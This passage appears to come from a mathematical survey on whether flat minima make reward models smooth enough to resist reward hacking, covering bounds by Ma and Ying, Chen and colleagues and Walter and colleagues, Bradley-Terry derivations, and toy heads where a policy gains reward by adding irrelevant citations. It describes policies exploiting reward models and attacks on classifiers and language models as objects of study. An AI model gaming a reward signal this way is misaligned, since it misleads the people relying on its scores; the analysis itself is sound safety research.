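The bound can be well above the true value. In the example above, suppose (3, 4) is the only training input and its target is 11. The gradient for w contributes 25 to the trace, and the gradient for a, which is w·x = 11, contributes 121. The bound on the squared steepness is therefore (5/25) × 146 = 29.2, while the true value is 5, and the entire difference comes from including the curvature along a in the trace.

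In a network with a single linear layer, f(x) = w·x, the trace does not measure steepness. The input gradient is w everywhere, but the trace is the average of ‖xᵢ‖², which is the same for every w. The inequality remains true only because ‖w‖² appears on both sides. Flatness can indicate smoothness only when the network has more than one layer.

The bound also limits only an average over the training examples. With 10,000 examples, the gradient norm at one of them could be 100 times the root-mean-square value.

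### Ma and Ying's experiments

Besides the inequality, Ma and Ying give a reason why training might find flat minima. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. It can settle at a minimum only if small displacements do not grow from one step to the next. For square loss at exact fit, they show that this requires the squared derivative of the output with respect to each weight, averaged over the examples, to be at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A related condition limits the average fourth power of the derivative to 4B/η², where B is the batch size. Larger learning rates and smaller batches therefore rule out more of the sharp minima.

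These limits are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. At a learning rate of 0.1, summing the first limit over roughly 890,000 weights, about as many as in one of the networks they trained, allows a Hessian trace of up to 18 million.

Ma and Ying trained image classifiers with different learning rates and batch sizes, running each combination five times. One was a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on 5,000 pictures of clothing from five classes of the FashionMNIST dataset. Another was a convolutional network, VGG-11, trained on 2,000 photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10. They trained both for 100,000 steps to get close to a minimum. They then compared the root-mean-square gradient of the output with respect to all the weights to the root-mean-square gradient with respect to the input.

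The two quantities rose and fell together across the runs, and both were small after training with large learning rates and small batches. A residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern. Ma and Ying present these results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients.

Some of this agreement follows from the algebra. Both gradients contain the factor g, so anything that shrinks g shrinks both unless W₁ changes enough to compensate. In the FashionMNIST network, the norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and was 2.27 at step 50,000. The factor ‖W₁‖² in the bound therefore grew almost fivefold and then stayed nearly constant. The agreement in the convolutional network is more informative because the inequality does not guarantee it for reused weights.

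### Geometric complexity

The evidence so far comes from comparing networks after training. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) instead regularized the weights during training and measured the effect on geometric complexity, the average squared norm of the input gradient over the training data. Ma and Ying bound the same quantity. An earlier paper, *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021), had argued that regularizing the weight gradient also regularizes the input gradient, through the spectral norms of the layers.

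In Dherin and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, geometric complexity fell when they strengthened a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, penalized large weights directly, or corrupted more of the training labels. Label noise is relevant because, with square loss, it makes SGD favour solutions where the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is small. At exact fit, the squared size of that gradient is the Hessian trace.

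Cause and effect are clearer here than in a comparison of finished networks, but the result could still have other explanations. A strong penalty can keep a network from fitting its data, and a constant function has a geometric complexity of zero. Measuring each network at its highest test accuracy, as Dherin and colleagues did for the penalty on large weights, reduces this problem. They also note that geometric complexity can be low while the Lipschitz constant is high, because the function may be steep where there are no training data.

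Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, summarize the theory as a result for dense layers, with a similar result for special attention layers. These experiments penalize the slope of the loss along the training path, which is related to but different from the loss's curvature at the end of training.

Another argument links SAM to input gradients without using the first layer. *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that every direction in the network's output responds to the weights by at least some minimum amount. Training that shrinks the weight gradient on an example then lowers a bound on the input gradient, if the ratio between the output's sensitivities to inputs and to weights stays about the same. For a single output, such as a reward, this argument is almost circular.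 By the chain rule, the norm of the loss's input gradient equals the norm of its weight gradient times ‖∇ₓr‖/‖∇_θ r‖, so assuming that this ratio stays constant amounts to assuming the link between the two gradients.

### Extending the bound to every layer

A network with a smaller trace can still have a higher bound, because the factor in front of the trace also differs between networks. If one network has half the trace of another but twice the first-layer norm, its bound is twice as high. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, therefore argue that Ma and Ying's inequality does not by itself explain the correlation they observed. They make two main changes.

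The first concerns small inputs. Ma and Ying divide by the smallest input norm, so a single nearly blank image can make the bound very loose. Chen and colleagues bound the average of ‖∇ₓf‖, which they call maximum local sensitivity, and use the average of 1/‖xᵢ‖² instead of its largest value. If 999 images have norm 10 and one has norm 0.1, this change lowers the factor multiplying ‖W₁‖ from 10 to 0.33.

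The second change uses all the linear layers. The input to layer l is some vector xˡ, which the layer multiplies by its weights W_l, so the three-step derivation works there too:

‖∇f with respect to xˡ‖ ≤ (‖W_l‖/‖xˡ‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W_l‖

Chen and colleagues add up the left-hand sides over the layers and average over the examples. They call the result network maximum local sensitivity. The squared weight gradients of the separate layers add up to at most the squared gradient over all weights, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

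network sensitivity ≤ √(average over examples of Σ ‖W_l‖²/‖xˡ‖²) · √tr(H)

For f(x) = a(w·x) with the numbers above, the output has sensitivity √5 to the input and 1 to the hidden value, a total of 3.24. The network-wide bound on this total is √(5/25 + 1/121) × √146 = 5.51, about 1.7 times the true value. The single-layer bound on input sensitivity is 5.40, about 2.4 times the true value of 2.24. The network-wide bound is proportionally closer because it uses the curvature along a, which goes to waste in the single-layer bound.

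As a bound on input sensitivity alone, the multi-layer bound is never tighter than the single-layer one, because it contains the first layer's term plus others. It is the stronger result for understanding what sharpness measures, but the improvement matters less for reward hacking because a policy can change only the network's input.

#### When the correlation fails

Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of three settings, varying the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. The settings were VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, LeNet (a smaller convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and a four-layer fully connected network on FashionMNIST. In all three, sharpness correlated positively with input sensitivity, and the network-wide bound correlated positively with network sensitivity. However, the single-layer bound correlated negatively with input sensitivity for the FashionMNIST networks, so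 those with a lower ceiling on their sensitivity tended to be more sensitive.

They attribute this reversal to the factor in front of the sharpness, but their own breakdown of the inequality suggests a slightly different account. A version of the bound that keeps this factor but uses only the gradient for W₁ correlated positively with input sensitivity. The correlation turned negative only after the step to the gradient for all weights, where the bound also lost most of its tightness. The factor therefore causes problems when combined with curvature in the later layers, as with the weight a in the small example.

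Within a single training run, the factor changes less. Chen and colleagues tracked VGG-11 during training with learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and batch sizes of 8, 20 and 32, averaging over five starting points and 100 inputs. Sharpness and input sensitivity fell together once the training loss was close to zero. On test images, however, both rose during training, and sharpness was highest on the images that the network misclassified.

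Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Across 181 models, they found no correlation between unnormalized sharpness and sensitivity. A general positive trend appeared after they scaled each weight's perturbation by the size of the weight and multiplied the squared input sensitivity by the squared norm of the input. Even then, several MobileViT and FastViT models lay far from the trend. Ranking reward models with different architectures by their raw Hessian traces would therefore be a poor way to find the smoothest one.

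### The same steps for preference pairs

These results rely on square loss. The Bradley-Terry loss, which is cross-entropy applied to the margin, behaves differently. Chen and colleagues warn that Hessian measures are unreliable for cross-entropy because a network with large weights can have both a very low loss and a small Hessian trace. The following derivation for the Bradley-Terry loss is not taken from a published source, but it needs only the chain rule and the steps above.

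For one pair with margin m, the loss −log σ(m) has first derivative −(1 − σ(m)) and second derivative σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) with respect to m. The Hessian with respect to the reward model's weights is then

σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) ∇m ∇mᵀ − (1 − σ(m)) ∇²m

With square loss, a good fit removes the second term but does not shrink the first. Here a large margin shrinks both terms at nearly the same rate, so the second term, which contains the curvature, does not become negligible relative to the first.

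The curvature term vanishes if the margin is linear in the trained weights, as when the developer trains only a linear head on fixed features. In that case ∇m is h₊ − h₋, the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response. In a plain feedforward ReLU network, the output is piecewise linear in each single weight, so the term drops out of the trace of the Hessian, though not out of the whole Hessian. Neither condition holds for a transformer in which every layer is trained.

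Suppose the curvature term contributes nothing to the trace, and call the pair's trace T. Then T = σ(m)(1 − σ(m))‖∇m‖², and the gradient of the margin satisfies

‖∇m‖² = T / (σ(m)(1 − σ(m)))

With square loss at exact fit, the corresponding factor in front of T is 1. For the Bradley-Terry loss it depends on the margin:

| Margin m | σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | Factor in front of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
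| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 57 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 405 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The trace can be small at a margin of 10 even when the gradient is very large. Reward training also increases margins, because the loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows. With a linear head on fixed features, tripling w makes the reward three times as steep in the features, but it also raises a margin of 2 to 6, which cuts the trace by a factor of 43.

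#### Only differences enter

The second weakness comes from pairing the responses. The inequality for a single response requires the gradient of that response's score, but the Hessian contains only the gradient of the margin, and the same weights score both responses. For a one-weight reward model r(x) = kx, the margin is k(x₊ − x₋), the function for which the inequality failed earlier.

Let g₊ and g₋ be the backpropagated gradients at the first layer for the two responses, and x₊ and x₋ the two inputs. The margin's gradient for W₁ is

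g₊x₊ᵀ − g₋x₋ᵀ

Let κ be the cosine of the angle between g₊ and g₋ times the cosine of the angle between x₊ and x₋. If κ is between 0 and 1, the squared norm of this difference is at least (1 − κ) times the sum of the squared norms of its two parts. Combining this with Ma and Ying's steps gives, for one pair,

‖∇ₓr(x₊)‖² + ‖∇ₓr(x₋)‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² T / (s² (1 − κ) σ(m)(1 − σ(m)))

where s is the smaller of ‖x₊‖ and ‖x₋‖. When the two inputs are similar and the network processes them similarly, κ is close to 1 and the bound becomes very large. With κ = 0.9 and a margin of 6, the factor 1/((1 − κ)σ(m)(1 − σ(m))) is about 4,050. With κ = 0 and a margin of 0 it is 4.

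The cancellation occurs for the same reason that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If the score is steep at both responses in a way that depends on the same weights, the Hessian may barely reflect that steepness.

#### Label smoothing

Chen and colleagues note that their theory extends to logistic loss with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability from 1 to slightly below 1. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, if the target probability that people prefer y₊ is p, the first derivative of the loss becomes σ(m) − p and the second derivative is unchanged. Smoothing helps because σ(m) equals p at exact fit, so the curvature term vanishes for any network and the remaining term has weight p(1 − p).

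With p = 0.9, the target margin is 2.2 and the factor in front of T is 11, no matter how long training continues. Disagreement among annotators about a pair has the same effect if the dataset records their votes. This fixes the problem with large margins but not the cancellation between paired responses.

### Which input the argument covers in a transformer

For a vision transformer, x can be the pixels, but for a text reward model the argument applies to the embeddings because tokens are discrete. Representing tokens as one-hot vectors makes the embedding table the first weight matrix, but vectors with fractional entries don't correspond to any text.

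The first attention layer is an awkward choice for W₁ because a skip connection also carries the embeddings around it, so part of the input's effect never passes through the layer's weights. Chen and colleagues handle this for a simplified residual network by bounding how much each layer adds to the sensitivity of the layers after it. When they sum over the layers, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the part that sharpness controls plus the norm of the last layer's weights. In a reward model, the last layer is the linear head, so this norm is ‖w‖.

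The embedding table links weight sensitivity to input sensitivity more directly. The network looks up each token's embedding in the table, whose entries are weights. If a token occurs only once in a sequence, shifting its embedding by δ has the same effect on the score as shifting its row of the table by δ. The score's gradients with respect to the embedding and the row are therefore equal, with no factor ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ between them. If the token occurs several times, the chain rule gives the row's gradient as the sum of the embedding gradients at all its positions, and these may cancel.

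The same reasoning applies to pairs. The prompt's tokens appear in both sequences, so their contributions to the margin's gradient can cancel, but this doesn't matter because the policy cannot change the prompt. If a token occurs once in one response and nowhere else in the pair, its contribution does not cancel. If the curvature term is again set aside, the squared gradient of the score with respect to that token's embedding is at most T/(σ(m)(1 − σ(m))). This bound requires the trace T to include the embedding table, so it does not apply if the developer freezes the table and measures flatness only over the trained weights.

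## How far from the training data the guarantee reaches

The inequalities in the previous section limit the slope of a network's output at the training inputs. A slope describes only very small changes, but a policy can move its responses a long way, so a guarantee against reward hacking would have to hold over a finite distance. The most detailed attempt to derive a finite-distance guarantee from flatness concerns image classifiers. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) show in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness limits how fast the loss rises around a training input, but only within a small radius. Farther out, they find large flat regions where the classifier is confidently wrong.

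### Relative flatness

The result builds on a measure that Petzka, Kamp and colleagues introduced in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021). They split a network into a feature extractor h and a layer of weights w that multiplies the features. As in the first-layer identity above, changing the features by Ah has the same effect as changing the weights by wA, for any matrix A: w(h + Ah) = (w + wA)h. Because wA grows with w, they multiply the curvature by the size of the weights. For a single output, the measure is κ = ‖w‖² tr(H), where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to w alone. Multiplying h by a positive constant and dividing w by it changes tr(H) but not the scores or κ. Across 110 minima of a small image classifier, the measure correlated more strongly with the generalization gap (expected loss on new data minus training loss) than the ordinary Hessian trace or the norm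 of the weights did. Petzka and colleagues call the measure relative flatness, although it is large at sharp minima. Walter and colleagues call ‖w‖² tr(H) relative sharpness and also use it for networks with several outputs, where it is an upper bound on the original measure.

### From a change in the input to a bound on the loss

In these classifiers, w is a matrix with a row for each of k classes and a column for each of m features. The softmax function turns the class scores wh(x) into probabilities, and the loss is minus the log of the correct class's probability. Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to ξ, a distance of at most δ. The proof has three steps:

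1. If h has Lipschitz constant L, the features move by at most Lδ. If the features at x have length at least r, one can write the new features as h(ξ) = h(x) + ΔAh(x), where A is a rotation or reflection and Δ ≤ Lδ/r.
2. The identity from Petzka and colleagues turns this into a change in the weights: wh(ξ) = (w + ΔwA)h(x). The loss at ξ with the original weights equals the loss at x with the shifted weights, provided the correct class is the same.
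3. A Taylor expansion in the weights bounds the rise in loss by a slope term Δ‖w‖‖∇ℓ‖, a curvature term ½Δ²κ and a remainder that depends on third derivatives. At a minimum the slope term is zero.

For inputs of length at most 1, this gives Proposition 8:

ℓ(ξ) − ℓ(x) ≤ (L²/2r²) κ δ² + (kmL⁶/24r³) δ³

The curvature term covers the worst direction. Petzka and colleagues earlier averaged over random directions, which makes the term smaller by a factor of m.

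Proposition 9 turns the bound around and gives a radius δ within which the loss rises by at most ε. As κ goes to zero, this radius approaches a finite limit:

δ = (r/L) · (24ε/(kmL³))^(1/3)

For other values of κ, the proposition gives δ as proportional to ε^(1/3)/(Lκ^(1/3)) + rkmL²/κ. This cannot be right near κ = 0, where the second term grows without bound. The preprint's proof divides aΔ³ + bΔ² = ε by a but incorrectly writes the resulting coefficients as a/b and ε/b instead of b/a and ε/a. Solving Proposition 8 directly avoids this error and confirms the limit. When κ is large, the radius is about (r/L)√(2ε/κ).

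The table gives the solution for 10 classes, 512 features, r = L = 1 and an allowed rise of ε = 0.1.

| Relative sharpness κ | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed radius δ | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.078 |

Cutting κ from 1,000 to 100 almost triples the radius, but cutting it from 10 to 0 increases the radius by only a tenth. The gains shrink because κ measures the curvature only at x, while the cubic term allows for curvature that appears away from x. With two classes, for example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.000045 at a margin of 10 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a margin of 0. Any path from a correct to an incorrect prediction passes through a margin of 0, however flat the loss is at x.

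The limit may be even lower than Proposition 9 implies. The weight change in step 3 has size Δ‖w‖, so the third-order term should contain ‖w‖³, which the preprint's remainder omits. With this factor, enlarging w to make the loss flatter also shrinks the limiting radius in proportion to 1/‖w‖. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

### What the bound takes for granted

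Much of the smoothness in this result comes from the proof's assumption that h is Lipschitz. Doubling L with r fixed divides the limiting radius by four, so a network with a perfectly flat last layer and a very steep feature extractor would have almost no guaranteed radius.

For a reward model with a linear head, the same premise limits the change in score to at most ‖w‖Lδ, whatever the curvature of the training loss. Relative sharpness adds information only about the loss.

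The proof also drops the slope term, which is harder to justify than it looks because the gradients on single examples are usually nonzero at a minimum of the training loss, even though their average is zero. Opazo's three-example dataset shows how much this can matter. For a single example with a definite label, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, because more confidence in the right class always lowers the loss. With two classes and a margin of 4, reducing the margin by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.009 through the slope and by 0.002 through the curvature, so the dropped term is about four times as large as the one the proof keeps.

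Walter and colleagues measure sharpness only in the last layer and argue that this should be enough. In a ReLU network made of linear, convolutional and batch-normalization layers, all the curvature comes from the loss. Each layer passes the Hessian back to the layer before it, multiplied on both sides by its own weights, so if the Hessian is zero at the output, it is zero in every layer. Walter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the preprint that the argument excludes transformers, because attention can add curvature.

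Even in a ReLU network, a Hessian that is small at the output can grow as it propagates back to earlier layers. Walter and colleagues estimated relative sharpness in five layers of a WideResNet while attacking 500 images. Sharpness changed in a similar way during the attack in all five layers, but the plotted values were in the tens in the last layer and exceeded a thousand four layers earlier.

### Basins with abrupt edges

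To test the theory, Walter and colleagues changed the sharpness of trained classifiers without retraining them, by scaling the last-layer weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. This multiplies every class score by s, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. For images the network classifies confidently, a larger s makes the loss flatter. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and three other architectures and CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

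They then followed each image along the path of a weak attack. The attack, projected gradient descent, takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest while staying within a fixed distance of the original image. Here it took 25 steps within a distance of 0.025, and the original network still classified 90.33% of the attacked images correctly.

As the theory predicts, the loss rose less in the flatter networks, and hardly at all for the largest s. The loss curves also had different shapes. In the example that Walter and colleagues plot, the loss at s = 0.5 rises steadily from the first step, while at s = 50 it stays almost constant for most of the path and then rises sharply. They call the flat stretch a basin.

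A two-class calculation shows how multiplying the margin by a large scale s produces the abrupt edge. Suppose the unscaled margin starts at 1 and each step of the attack lowers it by 0.1. With s = 0.5, the loss rises gradually from 0.47 to 0.72 over eleven steps. With s = 50, the scaled margin starts at 50 and falls by 5 per step. The loss is still only 0.007 after nine steps, but it is 0.69 after ten and 5.0 after eleven. In both cases, the margin reaches zero at step ten and the prediction changes at step eleven.

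The basin was wider when relative sharpness at the original image was lower, though this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

Relative sharpness, the curvature multiplied by ‖w‖², still depends on the scale of w. It stays the same if h shrinks as w grows, but here h is fixed, so scaling w changes the class scores. Multiplying w by s multiplies ‖w‖² by s², while the curvature eventually shrinks exponentially as s grows. At an initial margin of 1, doubling w raises relative sharpness by a factor of 2.1, and multiplying w by 10 lowers it by a factor of 43.

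The scaled networks can appear far more robust than they are. A stronger attack, which may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, reduced the original network's accuracy to 0%. At s = 100, accuracy under the same attack was 93%, as high as on unaltered images. But the scaled networks misclassified every adversarial image computed for the original network. The attack failed to find these errors because the gradient of the loss had almost vanished.

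A policy doesn't have this difficulty, because it maximizes the reward model's score, not the training loss. With a linear head, the scaling that flattens the loss also makes the score steeper.

Adversarial training gave a wider margin of safety without making the loss flatter. When Walter and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on attacked images, its basins were about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, but its Hessian trace was slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. They attribute the difference mainly to lower confidence.

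### Flat regions of confident error

For softmax and cross-entropy, relative sharpness has an exact formula. If ŷⱼ is the probability that the network assigns to class j, then for a single image

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖h(x)‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)

The sum is large when the network is undecided and close to zero when it is confident. With two classes, it is 0.5 at even odds and 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%. The formula does not use the correct label, so confidence in the wrong class lowers κ just as much as confidence in the right one.

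Attacks on CIFAR-10 images behaved as this formula implies. Walter and colleagues ran ten steps of the stronger attack on the original network and measured relative sharpness after each step. Sharpness rose quickly to a peak near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero as the loss kept rising and eventually levelled off. The attacked images ended up in broad regions where the network was confident and wrong. Walter and colleagues call such a region the "Uncanny Valley".

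In a preliminary test on a WideResNet, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated original from attacked images with 92% accuracy. Walter and colleagues did not compare this detector with existing ones.

They also ran an established prompt attack on three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. Sharpness along the example paths they plot first rises and then falls, as with the images, but it remains in the thousands. The evidence for flat regions of confident error is therefore much stronger for image classifiers than for transformers.

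### From classes to preference pairs

In a reward model, a confident error is a large margin with the wrong sign. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.0025 at both m = 6 and m = −6. The loss is 0.0025 at m = 6 and 6.0025 at m = −6, so training strongly corrects such an error if the pair is in the training data. A policy's new response has no label, so nobody can compute the loss. One can still compute the curvature with respect to the linear head, but for margins of the same size it is equally low whether the preference is correct or incorrect.

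Suppose people prefer a response from the initial policy to the hacked responses that the policy later produces. The reward model at first scores the preferred response 2 points higher, but as the scores of the hacked responses rise, this margin falls to 0 and then to −6. The curvature rises from 0.105 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.0025, much as in the attacks on classifiers. The score of the hacked responses rises by 8 points without such a peak, and its gradient with respect to the features is w throughout.

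The first two steps of the proof carry over to a reward model with a linear head, if h is Lipschitz over all the responses that the policy can reach. The Taylor expansion carries over as well and becomes simpler. Moving one response by δ shifts the margin by at most c = ‖w‖Lδ, so by the chain rule the loss on the pair rises by at most

(1 − σ(m)) c + ½ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) c² + c³/62

The last coefficient comes from the largest third derivative of the loss, about 0.096, divided by six. The numbers of classes and features no longer appear.

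The justification for dropping the slope term does not carry over to training on ranked pairs. If some weight vector w ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying w by a number greater than 1 lowers the loss on every pair, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. Disagreement among annotators can create a finite minimum, but the slopes at that minimum cancel only on average. With label smoothing, however, the slope is zero on every pair that the model fits exactly.

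The curvature at the start also understates how much the loss can rise. At a margin of 6, a shift of c = 3 changes the score by 3 points and raises the loss by 0.046. The slope contributes 0.007 of that rise and the starting curvature contributes 0.011. The higher-order terms contribute the rest, more than half, because the curvature grows over the shift.

Preferences can also violate the assumption that a small change to the input leaves the correct label the same. In image classification, slightly altering the pixels should not change the class, but changing one digit of a mathematical solution can reverse which answer people prefer. Petzka and colleagues tested this assumption on synthetic data by moving the classes closer together, with 100 datasets of 500 points at each separation. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap weakened as the labels became less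 constant around each point, and eventually disappeared.

### Where the data thin out

Results on two-layer ReLU networks avoid the Lipschitz premise by describing the learned function directly. Such a network computes

f(x) = Σ vₖ · max(0, wₖ·x − bₖ) + a constant

Each neuron is zero on one side of a boundary and linear on the other, so f bends only at these boundaries. As in Ma and Ying's analysis, the learning rate η limits how sharp a minimum training can settle at. For gradient descent, a minimum is stable if its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, and training can settle only at stable minima.

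For a single input variable and a network that fits the data exactly, an earlier result limits the total bending at a stable minimum:

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The function g depends only on the training inputs. It is typically largest near the middle of the data, decreases toward the outermost points and is zero beyond them. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several input variables.

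The extended version multiplies each neuron's bend by g, which depends on the square of the fraction of training inputs on one side of the neuron's boundary, along with other factors. The squared fraction is 0.25 for a boundary that divides the inputs in half, but 0.000001 for one that cuts off one input in 1,000. If a neuron is inactive at every training input, g is zero. Its outgoing weight can be arbitrarily large without affecting the training loss or the loss's Hessian, so flatness does not limit how steep the function becomes beyond the data.

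Depth can weaken the constraint further. Nacson and colleagues construct a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well at any fixed learning rate, but that a network with two hidden layers can represent at a stable minimum.

In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that the network fit the data exactly and examine what happens near the edge of the data. They assume inputs are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a neuron's boundary is at distance t from the centre, g shrinks like (1 − t)^(d+2) as t approaches 1. At t = 0.9 this is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. A high-dimensional ball also has most of its volume near the surface, where there is room for a very large number of separate caps. A flat network can have a neuron on each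 cap that fits the few points there with large weights. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering".

Flat solutions still generalize in this setting, but they may need enormous amounts of data. With n examples in d dimensions, their worst-case generalization gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), while the gap for solutions with small weights shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) or faster. At these rates, halving the gap in 100 dimensions takes at least 10¹⁵ times as much data for flat solutions, compared with at most about 16 times as much for small-weight ones.

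Liang and colleagues found the same kind of solution in an experiment, training a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a learning rate of 0.9, the network reached a flat minimum, yet each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, which means the network had memorized the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty on large weights, the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in both learning rate and penalty, but they show that a flat minimum can overfit badly.

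Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that how much flatness constrains a function also depends on the shape of the data. If all the inputs lie on a sphere, a plane can separate any one of them from the others. A network with at most one neuron per example can then fit any bounded labels, including random ones, at a flat minimum. With n examples and labels no larger than D, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian at that minimum is at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. If the inputs instead lie on a mixture of low-dimensional balls, the guarantee depends on the dimension of the balls, not the dimension of the surrounding space. In 50 dimensions, networks trained on noisy labels had an error of 1.02 for inputs on a sphere and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines.

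Real data are more encouraging because they often lie close to low-dimensional structures. In a test on 30,000 images of handwritten digits, gradient descent took far longer to overfit than it did on random Gaussian inputs. Errors were larger on images with low half-space depth, which is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any plane through a point. Depth is high in the middle of the data and zero outside their convex hull. A policy that moves away from the training responses may therefore reach regions where flatness constrains the reward least.

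These function-space bounds are all for square loss. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) study networks with one input variable under the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. They prove that flat solutions generalize almost optimally between the leftmost and rightmost regions where the network is uncertain. They also prove that some solutions that overfit and are falsely certain everywhere become arbitrarily flat as the weights go to infinity.

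## Rewards that are flat but steep, and smooth but sharp

The bounds in the previous sections allow a reward model to be flat but steep, or smooth but sharp. Four small constructions show how each can happen. The constructions and their calculations do not come from a published source, but they use only formulas already given, and a reader can check them by hand.

The first three use a reward model with two features and a linear head, r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Training changes only the head w = (w₁, w₂). The slope of the score with respect to the features is ‖w‖ everywhere. If the features of the preferred and rejected responses differ by u, the margin is m = w·u and the Hessian of the loss is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) u uᵀ. This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so its trace equals its largest eigenvalue.

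### A feature that never differs within a pair

Suppose h₁ measures the accuracy of a response and h₂ counts its citations. In every training pair, the preferred response is more accurate by 2 and both responses have the same number of citations, so u = (2, 0). Two heads fit these pairs equally well:

| | Head (1, 0) | Head (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
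| Hessian trace | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Slope in the features | 1 | 5.1 |

The loss does not depend on w₂. Shifting the weights by ε changes the margin by 2ε₁ under either head, so SAM's worst-case loss is also the same for both at any radius. Held-out pairs don't distinguish the heads either if their citations match too. But a policy that adds one irrelevant citation gains 5 points from head (1, 5) and nothing from head (1, 0).

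The two heads also rank responses differently. Best-of-n selection generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses whose accuracy and citations vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The response that head (1, 0) scores highest is, on average, 1.77 above the mean in accuracy. The one that head (1, 5) scores highest is, on average, only 0.35 above the mean in accuracy but 1.73 above it in citations.

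Training does not correct w₂ because it receives no gradient. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the gradient for a linear head is the prediction error, 1 − σ(m), times the difference between the two feature vectors. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight stays at its starting value, and if it differs only slightly, the update is weak. The paper also found that, among pairs with nearly the same predicted margin, the full gradient grew with the distance between the feature vectors. Reasoning pairs, in which a single mistake can decide the preference, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of the four categories in a standard reward-model benchmark. The paper's remedy, giving more weight to pairs with small distances, improved results on reasoning pairs by more than 5%. It cannot help when a feature does not differ at all, because the gradient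 for that feature remains zero.

A starting value of 5 is unrealistic for a new head. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random so that the whole head has a length of about 1, as Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. With 4,096 features, a typical weight is then 0.016, but many small weights can together have a large effect on the score. If the training pairs vary in only a quarter of the directions in feature space, the part of the head that receives no gradient has a length of about 0.87. Moving the features 10 units along it raises the score by 8.7 points. Ten units is a modest shift in one of Hong and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter reward models, where the feature vectors have lengths of around 180. This calculation treats the features as fixed, whereas full training also changes the feature extractor.

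Real reward models with similar validation losses can also behave very differently under optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models with 44 million parameters on labels without added noise. Their validation losses differed slightly, but these differences did not predict which models would suffer from over-optimization in best-of-n selection. The model with the highest loss did not, while others with lower losses did. Features that the preference pairs do not test could produce this pattern, but so could other kinds of error.

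### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying the head (1, 0) by 5 gives (5, 0). This raises the margin from 2 to 10 and makes the score five times as steep, while the Hessian trace falls by a factor of about 2,300, from 0.42 to 0.00018. The training loss also falls, from 0.127 to 0.000045, so training pushes the head in this direction.

Granziol (2020) points out in *Flatness is a False Friend* that weight decay should make a classifier sharper by shrinking its weights during training.

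Granziol tested this on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, trained for 1,000 epochs with three strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

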